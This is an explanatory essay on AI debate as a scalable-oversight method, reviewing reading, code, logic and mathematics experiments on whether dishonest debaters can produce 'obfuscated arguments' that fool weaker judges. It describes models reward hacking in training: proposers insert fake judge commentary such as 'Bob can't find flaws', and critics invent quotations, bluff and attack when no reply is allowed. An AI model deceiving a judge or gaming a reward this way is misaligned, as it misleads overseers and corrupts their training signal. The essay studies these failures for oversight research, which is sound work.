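Refutation may have mattered more in the debates between people. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet the consultants' judges did worse. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it but did not. But this also works only if the opponent could have found any flaw in the claim.

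### One question, worked through

For example, a story might be about a supply ship on its way to a distant colony, and the question might be why the captain turns back. The right answer is that she discovers the colony's distress call is a recording and nobody there is alive. The wrong answer is that the ship is running out of fuel.

The dishonest debater starts by accurately quoting the engineer's complaint that they have burned more fuel than planned. The honest debater searches the story for other mentions of fuel and finds the engineer's later report that they have enough to get there and back. The dishonest debater replies that the engineer is lying to calm the crew. The honest debater then quotes the scene where the captain checks the gauge herself and sees that the tanks are more than half full. The judge has now read only four or five sentences of a 5,000-word story, but has good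 reason to reject the fuel answer.

The dishonest debater could instead try to build an obfuscated argument, starting from a sub-claim that seems to have even odds of being true, such as "The engineer was lying". But the honest debater can reread every scene with the engineer. If one of them shows that the report was true, the honest debater quotes it. If the story doesn't show whether the report was true, the honest debater can point out that the dishonest debater has no quotation to support the claim.

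A physical system has facts that neither debater knows and that could turn out either way. A short story has far fewer, and its open questions are mostly about interpretation, such as whether a narrator is reliable. Khan and colleagues used only questions whose answers readers had rated as unambiguous.

In a real example from Parrish and colleagues, the question was what an alien ship cared about most. The false answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for it inferred the bounty hunters from the way the ship's machine talked about its masters. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can't confirm this without reading the story, but the debater defending the false answer could have refuted it by quoting a single mention, and had an incentive to look for one.

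### The conditions, one by one

These tests usually meet two of Barnes and Christiano's conditions for an obfuscated argument. First, both debaters know which answer is false because they have read the story, although debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. Second, a false case can depend on a small number of flawed steps. For example, the case for the fuel answer fails once the judge learns what the gauge showed.

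An obfuscated argument also has to be so large that a search is unlikely to find the flaw. These debates are far too short for that. A whole session in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, including the judge's questions, so an opponent can check every sentence against the story.

The most important difference is that debaters in reading tests can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. When a dishonest debater quotes a line out of context, the honest debater can look at the context. The dishonest debater usually knows what the quotation leaves out too, because the omission is what makes it misleading. In the physics debates, neither side could look up which step was wrong.

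The honest argument also doesn't have to be a long series of steps that must all be correct. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, or fewer than 1,000 characters from both sides together. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, to avoid debates that a single quotation would end, and honest debaters sometimes had to combine several quotations. But an argument made from four quotations has few steps where a dishonest debater could claim there is an unseen error.

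The last condition is that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. In these tests the honest debater can easily do so, because both debaters have the same short story and the judge knows it. If the honest debater says that the captain read the gauge and the opponent quotes no line that contradicts this, the judge can reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

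Better reading would have fixed most of the mistakes behind the wrong verdicts, but it would not fix an obfuscated argument. The accuracy and error rates that Michael and colleagues report correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates. In 11 of the 24, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. A debate could have more than one fault, and only one of the 24 debates was hard to follow even for an attentive judge.

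The team had no separate category for obfuscated arguments and looked for faults only in the debates that the judge got wrong. In its summary, the team attributes 52% of the errors in human consultancies to experts "obfuscating the relevant evidence". The word has a different meaning there, because those consultants knew where the damaging lines were and kept them from the judge.

### What the hidden passage stands in for

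Hiding the passage gives the debaters access to information that the judge lacks, as in the experiment with handwritten digits. Many supervisors will be in a position similar to the judge's. An AI agent may have read every file in a large program or every email in a legal case, while the person checking its work has read almost none of them.

The judge in these tests may be just as good at reasoning as the debaters. Khan and colleagues say their stronger and weaker models differed only in access to information, and that future models may be stronger in other ways. They also say the results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

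The judges in these tests also have no stake in the answer, because the questions are about fictional characters. A later experiment partly addressed this limitation by asking people with differing beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while their accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before it.

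Within these limits, the hidden-passage results count in favour of debate. They address one of the most obvious ways an expert can mislead a supervisor, which is to leave out inconvenient evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges got 25 consultancies wrong, and in 13 of those they failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In a debate, an opponent with access to the same story can supply that evidence. If debate had failed even with short texts and reliable quotations, there would be little reason to expect it to work on harder questions.

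The dishonest side could also be persuasive. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges still chose correctly in 84% of debates between experienced competitive debaters, who argued in free text, could try any tactic, and had a ranking as an incentive to win. Judges became more accurate as models became more persuasive, which is encouraging because greater skill could have mostly helped the dishonest side.

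Michael and colleagues qualify this last inference, noting that a dishonest strategy strong enough to break debate might exist and that their debaters may have failed to find it or given up too soon. They also say that some questions might lead both sides to give arguments too complex for the judge to follow, in which case they would want the judge to report uncertainty. Radhakrishnan describes a similar plan at Anthropic, under which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a clear case, partly to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments. A judge who abstains avoids rewarding the wrong side but leaves the question unanswered.

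### "Too underpowered"

In mid-2025, Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal and chief scientist at AISI, the UK government's AI safety institute, criticized the experiments that followed the proposal. He was commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the newer protocol. The protocol's proof of completeness assumes that honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes had written that the protocol should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into smaller ones. She thought it was still possible that such arguments rarely come up in practice.

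Irving agreed. He hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to probe for obfuscated arguments. He wrote that the datasets were important because follow-up experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had gone into the details.

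He did not name any studies or explain what the various ways were. "Underpowered" usually means that an experiment has too few participants or trials, but that can't be the main weakness of the hidden-passage tests. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements. Even the 154 human debates run by Michael and colleagues could have provided some evidence about how often obfuscation occurs. If someone had read them all and found no obfuscated arguments, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of such debates contain one. But this limit would apply only to debates about short stories with quotable evidence. Running ten thousand more of those debates would lower the limit without providing any evidence about debates on physics.

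In her reply, Barnes identified another weakness, which is that researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred experiments in which informed, well-trained judges engage deeply with each question and the protocol has to give the right answer very reliably. Irving answered that Barnes's experiments had set a higher standard for success than some of the later ones.

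The study by Michael and colleagues shows the difference between these standards. Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant ten percentage points. The scoring rule penalized judges for misplaced confidence and for extra rounds, and a judge who gave even odds at once and stopped would have scored −1. The average score was −1.24 in human consultancies and −0.89 in human debates, so debate was clearly better than consultancy but only a little better than refusing to decide. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were wrong 12% of the time. Some of these errors come from faulty questions, since the team estimated that the highest realistic accuracy was about 92.5%. A test with this much noise could easily hide an occasional failure of another kind.

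### Could a harder reading task contain the failure?

The failure requires debaters who know the answer from what they have read but can't point to the part of the text that shows it. Making the story longer would not be enough to create this situation, because a debater can search a thousand pages for every mention of fuel much as it can search twenty.

In the same discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggested a task in which debaters argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't, and a dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct. Both sides then have to argue about what makes a proof natural or clear. This works only if the debaters can't quote the book, because one quotation would settle the question. Even then, the honest debater can see exactly where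 the rival proof differs from the book's. The task would therefore test whether honest debaters can make a convincing case without direct evidence, but not what happens when they can't find the flaw themselves.

Michael and colleagues describe knowledge that comes closer, such as linguistic knowledge and expert intuition. They point out that their debaters could support an answer with a few quotations, whereas someone who has learned a complicated pattern from a great many examples may be unable to justify it briefly, or at all. Khan and colleagues make a related point about facts that a model has absorbed in training, which no quotation tool can trace to a source. Barnes gives the example of translation learned without any paired texts, which she credits to Christiano. In that case, a model may know something without having a compact argument for it.

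Translation could provide a reading test with known answers. The debaters would be fluent in a language that the judge doesn't know, and they would argue over what a passage means with no dictionary or grammar book to quote. A dishonest debater could defend a wrong translation with dozens of claims about word endings, idioms and word order. Fluent speakers often know at once that a translation is wrong but can't state the rule it breaks, so an honest debater might be certain of the meaning and still unable to say which claim was false. None of the QuALITY studies could have shown whether fluent models would get stuck in the same way.

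## Do tests on code, logic and mathematics with nothing hidden come closer?

In a full-information task, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able to understand it. Someone who can't program can read every line of a program and still not know whether it works, just as a layperson can read a whole physics argument without spotting the false step. These tasks are therefore closer to the physics debates than reading tests are. They still leave little room for obfuscated arguments, mainly because a debater can usually show that an answer is wrong without finding the mistake that led to it.

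The experiments in this section used models as they were, with no training to win debates.

### Two early attempts

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which weak models judged debates between stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's gains over consultancy in this study as smaller than in the hidden-passage tests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone, and that it could make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

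Obfuscation could cause a weak result like this, but so could many other things. For example, Kenton and colleagues themselves suggested that models fine-tuned to answer questions directly may be poorly prepared to judge debates.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots that a team at New York University ran with five human judges who could not program. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct after a debate or a consultancy.

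Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, and in 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The team dropped the project chiefly because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers. In the first pilot, a GPT-4 Turbo consultant had to argue that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world". It appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition", but the judge was not fooled. Claude 3 Opus, used in the second pilot, refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. On harder questions, the models defending right answers also made too many mistakes. The team did not count any of this against debate, since a test of debate needs a dishonest side that can fool people.

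With more skilled dishonest debaters, the pilots would have been a good test of whether laypeople can follow a dispute between experts, but probably not a test of obfuscation. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about a function that appears to convert a number to another base. The number 8 in base 3 is 22. But this function subtracts 3 where a real conversion would divide by 3, so it passes through 8, 5 and 2, writes down a remainder of 2 each time, and returns 222. A debater who defends 22 has to misstate one of these steps, and an opponent who can trace the function will know which one. In the second pilot, the team gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's execution. Any such record must first differ from the true one at some line, and an able opponent can find that line by comparing the two.

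### One answer and one critique

Elasky and colleagues used a format with only one answer, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. In the matching form of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They also tried shorter versions, in which the judge saw the solution alone or with only the critic's opening assessment.

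The code questions were 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic questions were the 120 puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

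The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. F1 combines two rates. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that really were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it catches no wrong answers.

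Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy for three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The gains were 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and 14.0 points for the larger of two Qwen pairings. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Debate made no detectable difference for the other two pairings.

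*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight.

| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Answer and first critique | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
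| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

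On the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. The share of questions on which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. With the Gemini models, for example, it fell from 18.3% to 8.3%. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three points. Catching wrong answers is more valuable for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

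Refutation seems to matter more here than in the reading tests. In the hidden-passage experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, two consultants who never answered each other closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. On the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own program, brought no detectable improvement; the judge needed someone to check the first program.

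The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but only 31% of the correct debate verdicts. With a critic present, it tended to summarize the two sides and choose one.

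Even the better judges may have relied heavily on the critic. On the code problems, the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded in June that much of the judging was probably "just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking they had reported in May. If they are right, the scores mostly measure how well the critic can classify answers, and are weaker evidence of whether arguments help a judge.

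### Why the debates stayed small

The rebuttals had no measurable effect in the three pairings where debate helped. On 94% to 99% of questions, judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict as judges who read only the solution and the critic's first assessment. In the weaker Qwen pairing, rebuttals moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but did not make the judge more accurate overall.

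This is good news for anyone who wants to label answers with little effort, but it means the debates ended before anything like an obfuscated argument could develop. The 2020 construction depends on splitting claims repeatedly, and a proposer who writes one program and receives one critique doesn't split any. The proposer might still write a long, tangled solution, but a contest program is usually short enough for the critic to read in full.

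The proposer was also not assigned a false answer to defend. It tried to give a correct solution, and the critic could agree with it. Someone who had worked on earlier adversarial debates commented on the June post that the format sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than debate. The researchers accepted that it was not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with consultancy, which doesn't force the consultant to lie. Wrong solutions in these experiments are therefore nearly always unintentional mistakes, whereas the physics team had deliberately looked for arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

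### A program refuted but not explained

One of the contest problems, "Blocked Points", is set on an infinite grid of points. The task is to find the minimum number of points to block so that no one can walk, one unit at a time, from a point within distance *n* of the origin to a point further out.

The proposer, gpt-oss-120B, submitted a program that starts with *m* = 1, doubles *m* until it is at least *n*, and prints 4*m*. In its last speech, the critic pointed to the case *n* = 0. Only the origin lies within distance 0 of itself, so blocking one point is enough and the correct output is 1. The program skips its loop and prints 4. The critic wrongly said it prints 0, but both outputs are incorrect.

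The proposer claims that the program gives the right answer for every permitted input, so the one failing input in this objection refutes the claim. The judge can check that input by following three short lines of code, and doesn't need to know why the proposer thought doubling was the right idea.

The failing input does not show where the main mistake is, though. Elasky and colleagues describe the formula as right for every *n* from 1 up, but this appears to be wrong. The blocked points have to form a ring. If *k* is the largest value of *x* + *y* among the points within distance *n*, the smallest ring has 4*k* points for any *n* above 0. For *n* = 4, the point (2, 3) gives *k* = 5, and no point within distance 4 gives 6, so the answer is 20.

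| *n* | Program prints | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |

The doubling rule happens to fit the first three positive cases and then fails. A decisive objection can still leave people mistaken about what went wrong. The critic refuted the program with an unusual case at the edge of the permitted range, but neither the critic nor the researchers' account mentioned the error in the program's central idea.

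The judge in this debate still accepted the program, with a stated confidence of 0.99. It wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0. The critic had supplied everything the judge needed, so this was a failure of judging.

The logic puzzles work in much the same way. In one of them, the Opus proposer's output grid had 165 wrong cells. In the consultancy, the judge accepted an elaborate explanation that the output was four copies of the input, some of them flipped. But in one of the puzzle's own examples, the bottom-right quarter of the output is not a copy of the input. Anyone who compares the two grids can reject the rule without asking how the proposer came to believe it.

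Barnes's perpetual-motion argument about the two water pipes was a refutation of this sort, but it couldn't settle the matter under the rules of that debate. A layperson also can't check such an argument as easily as they can trace a loop. The code and logic tests avoid both problems.

The answers in these tests are easy to check because researchers need to know which answers are right to score a judge, and they prefer tasks on which a machine can decide. Elasky and colleagues had trouble even with ordinary programming questions. In their review of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python problems, an automated check flagged 57% for faults such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test required nine. In the team's earlier experiments on this set, judges had accepted wrong answers far more often after debates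 than after seeing the answer alone, and the team blamed the faulty tasks. They left BigCodeBench out of their main experiments, which was sensible for measuring debate but favours questions on which a failing input or mismatched cell can settle the dispute.

A critic still has to find the failing input. Their figures imply that critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they saw, depending on the pairing, so the tasks were not trivial.

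### Mathematics

Mathematics might seem to leave more room for obfuscated arguments. If a proposer says that the answer to an olympiad problem is 300, there is often no single input the critic can try that would expose an error. The critic may have to solve the problem independently. If it gets 276, it has good reason to think that 300 is wrong without knowing where the proposer's solution fails, much like a physicist who rejects a claim because it violates a conservation law.

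The May paper left mathematics out of its main results because the datasets grade only the final number. Elasky and colleagues found that in one trial debate, the proposer answered 300 to a problem about sharing candy among 25 students, which differs from the official answer, and the critic declared the derivation sound. In another, the final number was correct, but the critic accepted without checking the claim on which the solution depended, that a certain expression is largest for a linear sequence. A scorer checking only the final number would count the second debate as a success, although nobody had verified the argument.

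The June results pool between 721 and 745 questions for each pairing. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on the larger Qwen pairing and by 6.4 points on gpt-oss, while the gain on the smaller Qwen pairing was not clearly different from zero. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because judges often did worse with consultancy than with no discussion at all. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate gained 4.9 points on the larger Qwen pairing, lost 5.0 on the smaller one and made almost no difference on gpt-oss. The researchers read transcripts and found that a consultant's defence led judges to accept wrong answers more often.

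That last result doesn't show obfuscation. A long and plausible defence misled the judge, but the consultant had no opponent, so nobody had tried and failed to find the error. The candy debate doesn't show it either, because the critic thought the answer was right. To show obfuscation, the researchers would need cases in which the critic had reached a different and correct answer, searched the proposer's solution for the error, and failed to find it. They report no count of such cases. Such cases may well be rare, because a solution to an olympiad problem fits on a page or two and a strong model can check every line.

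### Expert questions and short claims

Two other papers from 2026 moved away from tasks that a machine can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from three collections of very hard, mostly graduate-level problems. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the researchers' method, the models worked together to find the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement, and could change their answers.

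The weak judges were right 49.2% of the time after debates, 57.0% after reading each model's case with no exchange between the two, and 62.1% after the collaborative discussions. Arguing back and forth seems to have made it harder for these judges to choose. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have been more accurate than all three methods, at 64.6%.

Science questions of this kind have no failing input, and debates about them could in principle run into the problem Barnes saw in physics. But each model defended an answer it had reached on its own, so the debater on the wrong side usually believed what it said. The researchers also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable to a dishonest model as debate is.

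The collaborative discussions were more suggestive. At least 96% of them ended in agreement, and the judge adopted the agreed answer almost every time, so most of the remaining errors must be cases in which the model with the right answer gave it up. That model had failed to find the flaw in a false argument, but it had also stopped believing its own answer, so it was not in the position of an honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false. A stronger model might have seen the error at once. The measures Jiang and colleagues define cover the models' confidence, how the discussions ended and what the judge chose, but not whether the error lay in the crux the models named.

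Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of short statements about science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true and the false statement, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The effect of debate on model judges varied. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

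The judges in the studies by Kenton, Elasky and Jiang were all models, so this contrast means that some of the weak results may come from the judges rather than the arguments. The experiment by Carro and colleagues provides little evidence about obfuscation itself. They call their task "structurally simple" because its difficulty comes from specialist knowledge rather than a long chain of reasoning. The three hundred words about supersonic aircraft are also few enough to search.

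### What would count as a sign?

An obfuscated argument would leave a recognizable pattern in a transcript. The answer would be wrong, and the critic's private reasoning would show that it believed this for a good reason. But when the critic went through the solution, it would find each step plausible. In its speeches, it might attack one step, drop the attack when the proposer defended that step successfully, and move on to another, or it might doubt all the steps equally. Giving the same critic much more time would not help it find the error.

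Some false arguments in the transcripts look obfuscated at first but are not. In one debate about a correct program, the critic claimed to have traced the code and found that it gave the wrong output. Its trace left out a line that reduces a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. A judge who isn't running the program could easily believe such a trace, but the proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic only repeated its claim. The argument was not obfuscated, because the honest side could find the flaw.

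None of these researchers report looking for the pattern. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their format, because the theoretical analysis assumes a certain structure of argument and rebuttal and particular limits on computing power. This reason is not very convincing, because Barnes and Christiano's 2020 definition requires neither, and a single long solution with one untraceable error would meet most of it. A better reason is that a critic can refute a solution to Elasky and colleagues' tasks without tracing the error.

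The researchers did study how judges and critics reasoned. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and sorted the reasoning into types, such as doing one's own checking, taking a shortcut, or accepting the proposer's framing of the problem and testing the answer only against that. The researchers added categories for new behaviour, but none of the main types describes a critic who doubts an answer and can't find the error. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing. No person had checked these labels, but if they are right, critics mostly missed errors because they were convinced, which is an ordinary failure to notice a mistake.

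The format could also have hidden the pattern. The critic had to agree or disagree, and was instructed to agree with any reasonable solution. On the code problems, the original prompt told the judge to reject a program only if someone produced a specific failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. A critic with a well-founded suspicion but no failing input would have had little to gain by objecting. If it agreed, it would be counted as having missed the error, just like a critic who suspected nothing.

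One result weakly suggests that this was uncommon. When the researchers removed those instructions from the judge's prompt on the larger Qwen pairing, the debate score rose only slightly, from 0.833 to 0.847. If many critics had been voicing sound but unproven doubts, a judge that was free to act on them should have done noticeably better. But the critics' instructions stayed the same, so they may not have voiced such doubts. The saved transcripts include some of the models' reasoning, and a reader could search them for critics that suspected a wrong answer and then endorsed it.

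## Does training debaters to win produce obfuscated arguments?

A model that is only prompted to debate has little reason to produce obfuscated arguments, but reinforcement learning could give it a reason. This training rewards a model's many attempts at a task and makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. If wrong answers win more often when their errors are hard to find, training should favour hard-to-find errors, even if the model has no concept of obfuscation.

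Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on reading tests, where an opponent can find the flaw by checking the text. In 2026, researchers trained debaters on mathematics and simulated training on code, logic puzzles and formal proofs. The debaters learned dishonest ways to win, but most of these methods were crude.

### Training with a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a model's verdict. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in that verdict to earn more reward.

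One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes for the solution and the critic's was the share against, so a 6–2 vote for the solution gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

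The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when it trained without a critic and at 74.7% when it trained with one. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell while the reward kept rising. Stable accuracy matters because most real tasks have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

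The proposers trained without a critic learned to write fake commentary in the voice of the judge or an opponent. About 90% of their solutions contained it by the time training was 30% complete. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128 and added an invented review that included the line "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name), and the judge accepted the answer.

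The correct count is 704. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always the first letter typed after lunch. But if letter 7 is still on the pile, the secretary might type it before letter 9 arrives, which gives the order 7, 9. A critic could have refuted the solution by mentioning that one order.

The proposers did not develop these habits when a critic was present, but the critics developed habits of their own. In early trials they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a shorter account also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that critics under these limits still used bold type and capital letters and claimed that solutions contained a catastrophic,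 irrefutable flaw.

Some critiques were good. One problem asked for the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower bound for a related quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic identified this faulty step in fewer than 100 words, replying that at this bound a certain cubic equation has only one real root, whereas a valid solution needs three. The error was subtle, since the proposer's answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97.

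Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics then mostly bluffed. They made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply improved the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy, although the proposer also wrote in capitals and made accusations.

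### Critics that condemned everything

A smaller experiment from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer became more accurate and did better than one trained without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often calling it incomplete or not a proof. In a longer version of the debate, they first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in their final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers attributed this to the rules, under which the critic gained only when the solution was rejected and had the last word.

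Proposers improved while the judge got worse, which can happen as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, for example, a correct solution is four times as likely to win, so the proposer still has an incentive to get the answer right even though it usually loses.

The published results come from a single training run (one random seed) of each setup, on one dataset. Each turn could contain at most 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, so it had little left to learn.

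### Selecting the best of many attempts

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and submitted the one the judge liked best, a method called best-of-N. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom of a pool of *N*, the chance of its being the one submitted is

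(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above this solution, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% to about 18%, while the bottom half has a combined chance of less than 0.1%. The critic can select its most damaging critiques in the same way.

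The main experiments covered 28 questions from programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The group concluded that deeper debates are more resistant to judge hacking. However, rebuttals lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs.

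Selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. This is a null result for self-play, in which each side is meant to improve by competing against an improving opponent. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped far more than choosing the most damaging one, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their preliminary trials, critics that did not train alongside the proposer were no better, or even worse, than having no critic. The amount of optimization pressure might explain the difference. A proposer has few chances to find a fixed critic's weaknesses in ten draws from a pool of 50 solutions, but many in a long training run. Best-of-N also can't find a strategy that is missing from the pool, so it is a poor way to look for arguments that models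 seldom write unprompted.

### A flaw the critic could not demonstrate

One of Arcadia's programming questions came closer to obfuscation than anything else in these experiments. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two types of machine that could handle a given workload. It used a search method that works only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. But machines have to be bought whole, so the cost can go up and down repeatedly. The critic correctly identified this weakness and tried two examples, but the program gave the right answer on both, so the critic could only say that the search might fail in a larger case. None of Arcadia's strongest critiques contained a working counterexample.

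A small one exists. Suppose a large machine handles five units of work and costs 10, a small machine handles one unit and costs 1, and the workload is three units.

| Small machines | Large machines needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The program compares the second and third rows, finds that the cost is rising, and discards the fourth. It returns 10 when the correct answer is 3.

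The critic had identified the wrong step, so this was not an obfuscated argument. The critic lacked an example that would convince the judge, but would probably have found one with room to think. To save money, Arcadia had turned off the models' private reasoning, so the critics had to look for errors while writing their speeches. They often announced several flaws, withdrew them, and only then found a real one. Someone reading the transcripts could easily mistake this for a critic searching an obfuscated argument.

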